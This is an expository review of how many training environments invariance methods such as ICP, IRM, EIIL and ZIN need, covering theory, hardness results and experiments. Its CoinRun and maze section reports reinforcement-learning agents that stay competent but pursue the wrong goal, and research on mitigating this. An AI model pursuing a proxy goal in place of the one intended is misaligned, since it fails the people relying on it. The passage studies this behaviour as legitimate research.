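Restricting the class of functions the learner can choose from does lead to a theorem with a finite number of environments. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that environments are random draws from some population and that at least one function in the class has acceptable error in all of them. The learner picks the function whose worst error across the training environments is lowest.

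The number of environments the learner needs depends on the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of environments for which, however the set is divided in two, some rule in the class has low error throughout one part and high error throughout the other. If this dimension is D and the learner trains on m environments, its rule has unacceptable error in at most a D/m share of new environments, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A nearly matching lower bound shows that the learner cannot do much better in general.

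Dwork and colleagues also relate D to the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of a class's richness. It is the largest number of data points that the class's rules can label in every possible way. D is at most about the VC dimension times a factor that depends on the required margin between low and high error. Linear classifiers with 100 input variables have a VC dimension of 101, so as a very rough guide, 2,000 environments would be enough for acceptable error in 95% of new ones. If the environments are all similar, D can be as low as 1. For a class that contains every function, the VC dimension is infinite and puts no limit on D.

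ERM can fail even in this setting. Suppose one rule has an error of 30% in every environment, while another has no errors in half of them and 50% in the rest. The second rule has the lower average error, 25%, so ERM selects it even if an error above 30% in any environment is unacceptable.

The theorem guarantees low error only in new environments from the same population as the training ones. It does not show that the chosen rule uses causes, and it does not cover the distant environments in which the patchwork predictor fails.

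### Smoothness and other assumptions

Another reply is that realistic functions do not change behavior abruptly. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses this smoothness to bound the error in a new environment. The bound is the sum of the training error in the nearest training environment, an allowance for limited data, and a term for the distance between the two environments. The proof requires the final stage of the predictor to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

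Such a bound is most useful close to the training environments, so coverage is still needed. Smoothness alone wouldn't rule out the patchwork predictor either. In the example with 100 spurious dimensions, the balls end 14 units from their centers and the new examples lie about 22 units away, so the predictor can switch gradually in between.

*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) also gives theoretical guarantees for nonlinear models with hidden features, but only under an assumption about the distribution of the data. Its simulations used one environment without interventions and four with interventions. They generated ten observed variables from two hidden ones using a polynomial.

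Knowledge from outside the data can replace some environments. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) treats optimal performance in every training environment as necessary but not sufficient for success in new ones. It becomes sufficient if the environments are numerous and diverse enough, if the representation is already invariant, or if the learner can apply transformations that preserve the invariant features. For example, someone who knows that backgrounds are irrelevant could paste the same cow onto many backgrounds instead of collecting photographs from more countries.

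### Do trained networks find such solutions?

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the patchwork predictor exists, but they don't prove that training would find it. Neural networks are often thought to tend to learn simple functions. A function that tracks a separate ball around every cluster is not simple, so a trained network may never learn anything like it.

This is plausible, but much less of it has been proved. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xu and colleagues that an infinitely wide two-layer network correctly extends linear functions beyond its training data, if those data are diverse enough. That is encouraging, but the result covers only an idealized network and linear functions. It does not show that ordinary networks extend nonlinear relations correctly.

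A preference for simplicity can also favor the wrong features. As Kamath and colleagues note, background color is a very easy signal for a network to use when classifying cows and camels. A network that avoids the patchwork predictor might still learn a simple rule based on green backgrounds. Simplicity helps only if the invariant features are simpler than the spurious ones, or if the training environments have already ruled out the simple spurious rules.

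### Nonlinear relations among observed variables

Nonlinearity is a much smaller obstacle when the candidate causes are observed. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen extended invariant causal prediction (ICP) to nonlinear models in 2018, and Patel's theorem on which sets are invariant does not assume linearity. With diverse enough environments, the parents are therefore still the smallest invariant set, and two environments can still be enough. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* proves that three environments can determine a whole causal graph in some nonlinear models.

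ICP differs because it chooses among a finite number of sets of variables. For each set, the data determine the distribution of Y given those variables, so the learner cannot choose a function that hides a change. To compare these distributions, Patel uses kernel methods, which represent a whole conditional distribution without assuming a formula for it.

The region problem partly remains, because environments can be compared only where their data overlap. Large differences between environments make wrong sets easier to rule out in principle, but they also reduce the overlap and make the test less reliable. Patel compared several tests that were supposed to reject the true parents 5% of the time. On data with a linear mechanism, one rejected them 49% of the time and another always did. The test Patel adopted rejected them 6% to 9% of the time, depending on the mechanism.

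Nonlinear tests also need a lot of data. In simulations with 1,000 candidate variables, four parents and five environments, Patel looked for the smallest set that passed the test. The method never found exactly the right parents with 250 observations, and with 2,000 it found them in three of eight simulated models. There were always five environments, but with less data the test accepted too many wrong sets. It accepted an average of 25 of the 210 four-variable sets it could consider with 500 observations, and four with 2,000.

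## What if environments are unlabelled, small or costly to search?

The results so far assume that the learner knows which environment each observation came from and has unlimited data from each environment and unlimited computing time. Without labels or other extra information, no algorithm can reliably tell invariant features from spurious ones, however many environments the data came from. With limited data, the environment with the fewest observations can determine how accurate the comparison between environments is. Even when two environments are known exactly, finding an invariant set can be computationally intractable.

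### Mixing environments together

Peters and colleagues describe each recorded environment as a mixture of underlying settings. Pooling two environments averages their mixtures, which can hide the differences that ICP needs. In the eight-subset example, ICP reports X1 from environments A and B because the variance of Y is 3 in A and 6 in B. If A and B are the same size and a recording error swaps a quarter of their observations, the variance of Y becomes 3.75 in A's file and 5.25 in B's. ICP can still find X1, but it needs four or five times as many observations to detect the difference as reliably. If the error swaps half of the observations, the two files have the same distribution and ICP reports nothing.

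Mixing environments this way makes ICP miss causes but doesn't create false ones. The distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every setting and therefore in every mixture, so ICP's guarantee still holds. Pooling also helps by giving each combined environment more observations. Peters and colleagues suggest either choosing the grouping in advance or trying several and using a stricter significance level to allow for the extra attempts.

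### Splitting one dataset into several

A researcher with a single dataset can also create environments by splitting it. This is safe if the split depends only on a variable that Y does not affect, such as one recorded before Y was determined. Given its parents, Y is independent of any such variable, so the parents still form an invariant set.

Suppose Y = X1 + noise and X3 = Y + noise, where X1 and both noise terms have variance 1. If we split the data by whether X1 is positive, {X1} passes, {X3} and the empty set fail, and ICP correctly reports X1. If we split by whether X3 is positive, {X1} fails, because among observations with X1 = 0, Y averages 0.56 in one half and −0.56 in the other. But {X3} passes, because X3 determines its own sign, so the split adds no information about Y once X3 is known. {X1, X3} passes for the same reason, so ICP reports X3, an effect of Y, as a cause, and more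 data would not correct the error.

When the splitting variable is a candidate, it always forms an invariant set on its own, so ICP can report at most that one variable. Splitting on a variable that is not a candidate can let ICP report more, provided that variable has no direct effect on Y. Peters and colleagues leave open which causes a given split would identify.

### Inferring the environments

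If no suitable splitting variable is known, an algorithm can try to infer the environments from the data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method known as EIIL:

1. Train an ordinary model, called the reference model.
2. Divide the training examples into two environments so that the reference model violates invariance as much as possible.
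3. Train an invariant predictor, for example with IRM, on those two environments.

In step 2, the algorithm gives each example a probability of belonging to each of the two environments (*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, 2023). A related method, heterogeneous risk minimization, clusters the data instead. It alternates between improving the clusters and learning an invariant predictor (*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, 2023).

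The colored-digit task shows how EIIL can work. In the pooled training data, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and its color agrees 85% of the time, so an ordinary model relies mostly on color. For a model that uses only color, the most damaging split puts the examples whose color matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The relation between color and label then reverses completely between the environments, while shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. An invariant learner therefore keeps shape and drops color.

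EIIL depends on its reference model relying on the spurious feature, which is color in this experiment. Creager and colleagues varied the share of digits with a wrong label. When it was above 20%, EIIL generalized better than IRM did with the true environments. When it was below 10%, shape predicted the label better than color did, so the reference model relied on shape and EIIL failed. They leave open how to choose a reference model in general.

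### Why labels or extra information are necessary

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can solve this problem from inputs and labels alone. Their example has two yes-or-no features, shape and color, and two processes that could have generated the data.

| Process | Environment | Shape agrees with Y | Color agrees with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape causes Y, Y affects color | 1 | 75% | 80% |
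| | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| | Pooled | 75% | 85% |
| Color causes Y, Y affects shape | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| | 2 | 70% | 85% |
| | Pooled | 75% | 85% |

Two labelled environments are enough to see which feature has a stable relation to Y. Without the labels, the two processes produce the same distribution of shape, color and Y, so any algorithm must give the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for at least one of them.

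Lin and colleagues built both datasets from handwritten digits and tested the methods in an environment where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL had 67.2% accuracy when shape was the cause and 17.8% when color was. IRM, which was given the true environments, had 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

Their general theorem shows that for any such pooled distribution, a different process with different invariant features could have produced the same data. Pooling a thousand unlabeled environments instead of two does not remove this ambiguity, because the learner still has only a single distribution. A method can succeed only by making a further assumption. EIIL, for example, assumes that its reference model relies on spurious features.

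ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses an additional variable Z, such as the time or place of each observation. It looks for the split that most violates invariance, as EIIL does, but the split may depend only on Z. They prove that this identifies the invariant features under two main conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, no split based on Z gives further information about Y.
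- For every spurious feature, some split based on Z changes its relation to Y.

The first condition resembles the rule for safe splitting. EIIL can violate it because EIIL assigns each example to an environment separately and can use the example's label to do so.

One experiment tested ZIN, which infers environments from additional information Z, on predicting whether people in photographs were smiling when gender was a misleading clue. In the worst test environment, ordinary training had 47.6% accuracy. ZIN had the same accuracy when Z was a single annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 67.3% with seven annotations. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Changing the number of environments ZIN inferred had little effect, so the information in Z mattered more than the number of environments.

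### How far wrong sets must be from invariance

With unlimited data, any violation of invariance, however small, rules out a set S. With finite data, the violation must be larger than the estimation error to do so. Patel measures the violation by a discrepancy D(S), which adds up the squared differences between how Y depends on X_S in each environment and the average over environments. D(S) is zero exactly when S is invariant. The margin γ is the smallest discrepancy of any wrong set under consideration.

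Suppose the estimate for each environment is off by at most ε. The estimated difference from the average is then off by at most 2ε, so an invariant set can appear to have a discrepancy of up to 4mε² across m environments. Patel proves that a test with this threshold makes no mistakes if

γ > 4m(1 + √m)²ε²

The required margin grows from about 47ε² for two environments to about 209ε² for five. Adding environments can also raise the discrepancy of wrong sets, because D(S) is a sum over environments. But adding one that differs little from the others may make the guarantee harder to satisfy, even though it could do no harm with unlimited data.

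The error ε depends on the smallest environment, because the learner has to estimate the relation in every one. For example, suppose we compare the variance of Y in two environments, where it is about 1 in both. With 50 observations in each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28. Increasing one environment to 10,000 observations reduces it to 0.20, but so does increasing both to 100, which takes only 100 more observations in total.

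A learner must also test many sets of candidates and get many of those decisions right. In simulations with eight candidate parents and 500 observations, Patel's test always accepted the true parents and rejected 92% of their proper subsets. Yet the true parents were the smallest accepted set in only three of eight models. With 2,000 observations, they were the smallest accepted set in seven.

### Tests that reject the true parents

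Environments that differ strongly are informative but can make invariance tests unreliable, as the nonlinear case showed. The table compares four of Patel's tests on simulated data with ten candidates, five environments and 2,000 observations.

| Test | Rejects the parents, linear mechanism | Rejects the parents, saturating mechanism | Rejects the parents plus a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare errors among similar predictions | 0.493 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
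| Generalized covariance measure | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Flexible regression | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible regression, compare errors among similar inputs | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

The first two columns of results should be 0.05, and the last should be as high as possible. The first test fits one regression to the pooled data, then compares errors across environments among observations with similar predictions. The test fails because very different inputs can lead to the same prediction, and the regression may be less accurate for some of them. If one environment contains more of the inputs that are predicted less accurately, its errors will differ even though the mechanism is the same.

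The generalized covariance measure predicts both Y and the environment label from X_S, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. When interventions are strong, X_S nearly determines the environment, and the method's assumptions about predicting the label no longer hold. Patel could reduce the rejection rate by changing a tuning parameter, but only to 0.133.

ICP's guarantee depends on the test accepting the true parents, so a rejection rate of 49.3% reduces a nominal 95% guarantee to about 51%. Patel adopted the last test in the table, which groups observations by their inputs and shuffles the environment labels within each group to see what differences chance would produce. Its rejection rate for the true parents is closer to the intended 5%, but it rarely detects a descendant that has been added to them. That weakness doesn't invalidate ICP's guarantee, but a learner that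 picks the most accurate invariant set would often include the descendant.

### Does IRM need less data than ordinary training?

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ordinary training (ERM) need. Its main theorems give no case in which IRM needs less data than ERM to reach the same predictor. IRM's advantage is that it can converge to the right predictor when ERM converges to the wrong one.

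If the relation between all the inputs and Y is the same in every environment, IRM and ERM converge to the same predictor. For a large class of predictors, their bounds on the data required are nearly equal. With a million possible predictors and a 5% chance of failure, IRM's bound is about 4% higher than ERM's, unless the tolerance for violations of invariance is very strict.

If some inputs are effects of Y, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM generally stays biased however much data it has. IRM can get within √ε of the invariant predictor, where ε is now the tolerance for violations, with a number of observations proportional to 1/ε². Halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. This result also requires sufficiently diverse environments. When Y is a polynomial function of the causal features, the number of environments in the theorem grows as the number of inputs raised to the degree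 of the polynomial. Ten inputs and a cubic relation would require on the order of 1,000 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues also trained IRM and ERM on colored digits, using two environments and between 1,000 and 60,000 images. The two performed similarly when the relation between all the inputs and the label was stable. When color was an effect of the label, IRM did much better at every sample size. When a hidden variable linked color to the label, ERM's error was 70% and IRM's was 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

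### Searching every subset

ICP tests all 2^p subsets of p candidate variables, which is about a million subsets for 20 candidates and 10^30 for 100. Peters and colleagues point out that the search can stop early if the empty set passes or once the accepted sets share no variable. The output is empty in both cases, so these shortcuts don't help when there are causes to report.

Assuming that Y has few parents helps much more. If Y has at most three parents, 100 candidates give 166,751 subsets to test. A preliminary regression can also discard candidates that do not help predict Y. Reducing the list to ten would leave 176 subsets, but ICP's guarantee may fail if the regression discards a true parent. To allow for this, Peters and colleagues lower the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α when the regression keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α.

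### What exactly is hard

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the search. In their problem, the learner receives the exact covariances of the candidates with each other and with Y in two environments, so there is no sampling error. It must decide whether any set of candidates has the same least-squares coefficients in both environments, with at least one of them nonzero.

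They prove that this problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of p, then every problem whose solutions are quick to check could also be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

The proof translates a logic problem, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant set. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "v1 or v2 or not v3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Seven combinations of values satisfy each three-term clause, and Gu and colleagues create a candidate variable for each combination. They add one more candidate, so 100 clauses give 701 candidates. In the first environment, every coefficient is 1 whichever set the learner chooses. In the second, they arrange the covariances so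 that all the coefficients equal 1 only if the set contains the extra candidate and exactly one candidate per clause, with no contradictions between them. Finding an invariant set is therefore equivalent to solving the logic problem.

The difficulty remains even when the environments are diverse enough to identify the answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for this case would provide a way to solve, with high probability, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, which most researchers also consider impossible. Approximating the answer is hard too, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a relative squared error below p^(−c) for any fixed c > 0.

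Adding environments does not remove this worst case, because the new ones could be copies of the first two. But the theorem does not show that typical datasets are hard, or that a search needs 2^p steps.

### Which cases remain tractable

Stronger assumptions can make the problem easy. Gu and colleagues show that a learner can test each candidate separately if the causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment and the environments are diverse enough. In the eight-subset example, three single-variable regressions per environment are enough to tell the parents from the child, because each parent's coefficient is 1 in every environment, while the child's changes between A and B.

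Correlated causes may have to be tested in larger sets. In the example with the youngest parent, the coefficient on X2 alone changes after an intervention on X2, and the effect of X2 is stable only when X1 and X2 are tested together. Gu and colleagues therefore let the user choose a maximum set size, k. For each candidate, their method finds the set of at most k variables, including that candidate, whose coefficients vary least across environments. It then fits a regression to the pooled data, penalizing each candidate in proportion to this variation. If every cause belongs to some invariant set of at most k variables, the causes receive no penalty, and a strong enough penalty on the other candidates leaves only the causal coefficients. The number of sets grows roughly as p^k, so the method is practical when k is small.

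Other methods avoid the search by restricting how environments can differ. Some assume that every linear mechanism stays fixed and that environments only add shifts or noise to the candidates. The two-environment version of subspace recovery also avoids the search, because its assumptions reduce the problem to computing eigenvectors.

Gu and colleagues tried their method on daily stock returns, with 199 predictors and two training environments of 100 days each. Setting k = 2 meant examining 19,900 sets instead of about 10^60. They measured performance by R², the share of variation a model explains, in the worst of four later periods. For one real estate company, their method had an R² of 0.131, and the best of the four other methods had 0.051. For a second real estate company, their method had an R² of 0.048, and all four others had a negative R², which is worse than always predicting a return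 of zero.

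## How many environments have trained models needed in experiments?

Two environments have been enough when researchers planted a single misleading feature in the data and varied its strength. With a few naturally different environments, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, invariance methods have rarely outperformed ordinary training (ERM). Experiments that vary the training data without adding more suggest that a small amount of the right variation can help more than a large amount of any other kind.

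### Two environments from 1,479 gene deletions

An early test of ICP on real data used gene activity in yeast. Peters and colleagues had activity levels for 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 mutant strains, each missing a different gene. Treating each mutant strain as its own environment would have left one observation per environment. They instead put the ordinary samples in one environment and pooled the mutants in the other. The second environment was therefore a mixture of many interventions, much like the one in their two-environment theorem.

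The researchers also used the deletions to check ICP's results. If ICP reported that gene A affects gene B, they checked whether B's activity changed in the strain without gene A. To keep that strain out of the training data, they split the mutants into three groups and left out the group containing the deletion of A whenever they tested A as a cause. They also left out the deletion of B, since that would intervene on the target. For each target, they used a preliminary regression to pick ten candidate genes, and ICP tested sets of up to three. They counted an effect as confirmed if deleting A moved B's activity below the 1st or above the 99th percentile for ordinary yeast.

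ICP reported eight effects that could be checked against the deletions, and six were confirmed. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, or less than once in eight tries. Four other methods got one or two of their eight strongest findings right.

ICP returned only eight effects, whereas roughly 800,000 pairs of genes show an effect by the same criterion, although some of these are chance results and many are probably indirect. ICP returned so few partly because the researchers set a very strict significance level and discarded any target for which no set of genes fitted well. When they relaxed the requirement for a good fit, ICP returned 21 effects, and the deletions confirmed nine. The study therefore supports ICP's reliability more than its ability to find causes. The deletions also can't distinguish a parent from a more distant ancestor, since removing either one can change the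 target.

Peters and colleagues also split survey data on 4,739 American school pupils into two environments, according to whether the pupil lived within ten miles of a four-year college. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. Of 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only a pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had a significant effect at 90% confidence. Both effects are plausible, but no experiment exists to check them.

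### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the colored-digit task, known as Colored MNIST, to test IRM. They built the data in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label in 25% of cases to get the final label.
3. Color the image red or green to match the final label, except in a fixed share of cases. This share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

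The table compares the trained models with two ideal rules.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without color | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule using only shape | 75% | 75% |
| Ideal rule using only color | 85% | 10% |

Two environments were enough because color was the only spurious feature and its relation to the label differed between them. When shape and color predict the same label, that label is right 92% of the time in the first environment and 96% in the second. When they conflict, shape is right 43% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Predictions from shape alone are right 75% of the time in both, so a learner that can only use relations that are the same in both environments has to ignore color. This agrees with the threshold in the linear Gaussian model, where one spurious dimension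 requires two environments, or three in borderline cases.

Because the researchers built the data, the test accuracy is easy to interpret. IRM's 66.9% means that the network mostly ignored color, although its predictions were not perfectly invariant. But the task does not show that IRM's particular rule was necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching features within each class could work equally well, because the digit shapes have the same distribution in both environments.

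### A few real domains

Later work found that IRM's success depends heavily on how researchers choose its settings, such as the weight of the invariance penalty. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a testbed called DomainBed to compare ERM, IRM and seven other methods on Colored MNIST and six other image datasets. Each environment, or "domain", took a turn as the test set while the networks trained on the other two to five. The comparison covered 45,900 trained networks and three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives the average test accuracies.

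| Data used to choose the settings | Colored MNIST, ERM and IRM | Other six datasets, ERM and IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% and 51.8% | 69.5% and 68.4% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 34.2% and 36.3% | 68.7% and 67.3% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% and 70.2% | 70.7% and 69.0% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over all three choices of test environment, so they are not directly comparable with the original ones. IRM had a clear advantage there only when the researchers chose the settings using images from the test domain, which a real user would not have. Choosing them with held-out images from the training domains can favor networks that use color, because color still predicts the label well in those images. Holding out one of two training domains instead leaves only one for training, and the invariance penalty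 requires at least two. Two environments may therefore be enough to identify the invariant predictor, but a learner needs a third to choose settings that lead to it. In earlier synthetic experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of three environments to choose the penalty weight.

On the other six datasets, IRM's average was one to two points below ERM's, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. DomainNet alone accounted for more than half of the gap. No method beat ERM's average over all seven datasets by more than one point.

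Invariance methods may have had little room to improve on ERM in these datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the domains change what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a drawing and a photograph of a dog are both labeled "dog". If that relation is already stable, ERM and IRM aim for the same predictor. Alternatively, the images may contain many spurious features, in which case a few domains would be far too few for IRM. Average accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations, and ERM's good results don't show that it found causes.

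Zheng and Teng (2026) try to explain this result in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*. They argue that ERM does well when the training domains differ strongly from one another. An earlier study blamed a shortage of domains, but they object that a shortage explains why methods do badly, not why ERM sometimes does well with so few.

### More environments, or more different ones?

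Several studies have varied the number of training domains. *Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization* (2023) averaged results over every way of dividing the domains into training and test sets, and found that accuracy fell markedly with fewer training domains. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) found that accuracy also depends on which domains a model trains on, even when their number is fixed. Adding domains made some methods less accurate, even though it gave them more data.

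*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) compared training on one, two, three and six domains in three image datasets. It reached six by mixing the visual styles of pairs of domains, so the extra domains contained no new photographs. The gap between test error and average training error generally shrank with more domains, but the results fluctuated when photographs were the test domain in one dataset, and the number of domains mattered less when clip art was the test domain in another. The gap can also shrink because training error rises.

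Zheng and Teng instead kept two training environments and changed how far apart they were. They compared a version of Colored MNIST in which color disagreed with the label in 10% of cases in one environment and 20% in the other to a version with rates of 10% and 50%. They found that performance rose roughly linearly with the size of the shift. However, widening the gap also makes color a weaker predictor of the label. Averaged over both environments, color agrees with the label 85% of the time in the first version and 70% in the second, compared with 75% for shape. When color and shape conflict, an ideal ERM classifier would therefore follow color in the first version and shape in the second. Its test accuracy would rise from 10% to 75%, even though ERM does not compare environments.

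Their regression experiment has a similar complication. It compares three environments with thirty, each with 10,000 observations. The predictors are a cause of the target and an effect of it, and the variance of the noise in the effect runs from 1 to 3 in the smaller set and from 1 to 30 in the larger one. ERM's weight on the effect is 1/(1 + average variance), so it falls from 0.33 to 0.06. But a single environment with a variance of 15.5 would give the same weight. ERM improves because the effect is noisier on average, and the number of environments has no separate influence.

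Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives bounds in which the number of observations required per domain is inversely proportional to the number of domains. Under these bounds, twenty domains would need half as many observations each as ten, so both would require the same total amount of data.

### Shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of diversity. The researchers trained text classifiers on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, always with two training environments. They created a shortcut, or misleading clue, by letting the label determine an inserted feature, by letting a hidden variable influence both, or by selecting examples in which a feature and the label tended to agree. At test time, they reversed the relation between the feature and the label.

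IRM had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and method, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For example, when the label determined a word inserted into the book reviews, ERM's test accuracy was 11.7% and IRM's was 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRM's accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's, because IRM did not use a clue that still predicted the label there.

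The classifiers were linear and took 768 features from DistilBERT, a small language model with fixed weights. Two environments were probably enough, despite the many features, because the researchers varied only one shortcut at a time.

The researchers then varied the gap between the two environments while keeping the average strength of the shortcut constant, which avoids the problem with Zheng and Teng's comparison. When the label determined the inserted word, a gap of 20 points meant that the word agreed with the label 75% of the time in one environment and 95% in the other. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. A small gap was often enough to help, and accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

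Results were weaker when the shortcuts were less artificial. In one experiment, models predicted people's professions from their biographies. In the two training environments, people had the gender more common in their profession 99% and 80% of the time. Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. But for attorneys and paralegals, it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

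In another experiment, actors' names were a misleading clue to whether a film review was positive. With a strong invariance penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on the original reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The names had associations from the language model's earlier training, so suppressing them may also have removed useful information.

These experiments show that the classifiers relied less on known shortcuts, but not that they relied on causes. A film's genre influences the words in its description, so a classifier that predicts genre from those words relies on effects of the target. IRM kept these words because their relation to genre was stable. The researchers also built all the environments around a known shortcut. In an earlier study of language inference that Grunenwald and colleagues describe, IRM helped little when the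 environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers designed them to vary a known bias.

### A hundred thousand levels and one coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

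The training levels had many different layouts, but in every one, running to the end also meant reaching the coin, so the 100,000 levels count as one environment for telling those two goals apart. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random placement in 2% of the levels, or 2,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

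This experiment is close to a direct test of whether a few different environments can do what many similar ones cannot. It does not test an invariance method, because the agents had no environment labels or invariance penalty. Ordinary training worked better because running to the end no longer always earned the reward.

In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to reach coins anywhere. Mazes seem to require more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed randomly in increasingly large regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a clue until the region was quite large.

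*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when a small share of informative levels might not be enough. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in 2% of levels. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.02 on average. If training only guarantees an average reward within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce that agent. Adding more levels in the same proportions would not help, because the result depends on the share of informative levels compared with the precision of training.

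They propose training on the levels with the highest regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns than the best possible agent would in the same level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels. They prove that agents that come close enough to minimizing worst-case regret avoid goal misgeneralization, as long as informative levels are available and the reward is correct in them. In experiments on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find such agents.

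A game score can also make an agent seem to have learned more than it has. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a retest of the original setup, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in about 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

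Even a consistent failure may not reveal what a network has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The reward estimates were highest at the wall where the coin usually sat, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same levels.

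### Learned world models

A world model predicts how a situation will change when an agent acts. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, trained such models on recordings of two to four agents in three simulated coordination tasks. Experts' actions depend on intentions that the model can't observe, so it may confuse the agents' habits with how the environment works. For example, it might learn that a car moves because the car beside it moved, when both were responding to a green light.

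To separate the two, the researchers made the agents act randomly a fraction σ of the time. This mild intervention varies the data without adding separate environments. As σ increased, the learned causal graphs became more accurate and the models predicted better when the agents followed new policies. With agents that acted adversarially, prediction error fell by a factor of up to about 100.

Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs also made better predictions in new conditions, but only because both improved with σ. Among models trained with the same σ, graph quality and prediction quality were unrelated. A model without an explicit graph also did as well as one with a graph when both were trained on the same data. The graph did help when the agents could see only part of their surroundings or when the layout was new, but models with a wrong graph did worse than models with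 none.

Accurate prediction in new conditions is therefore weak evidence that a model's explicit graph is correct. It also does not show whether the models without a graph learned the same causal relations in some other form.

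## How many environments does it take to recover a whole causal graph?

If researchers have measured the variables and can design the experiments, recovering every arrow among 16 variables can take 15 experiments that each randomize one variable, or five that can each randomize many. Environments that nobody designed can also be enough, but the number needed then depends on which mechanisms change. When the variables are hidden, many guarantees of recovering the graph require at least one intervention on each variable.

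Running invariant causal prediction (ICP) on each variable in turn would not recover the whole graph, because ICP requires its target's mechanism to stay fixed across environments. If every variable's mechanism stayed fixed, the environments would have the same distribution, with no differences between them to compare (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022, *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*).

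### What a single environment leaves open

Data from one environment can fit a model and its reverse equally well, as in the first worked example. If X is Gaussian with variance 1 and Y = X + Gaussian noise of variance 1, the same data also fit a model in which Y has variance 2 and X = 0.5Y + Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. Randomizing X would distinguish X → Y from Y → X, because Y would respond only if X causes Y.

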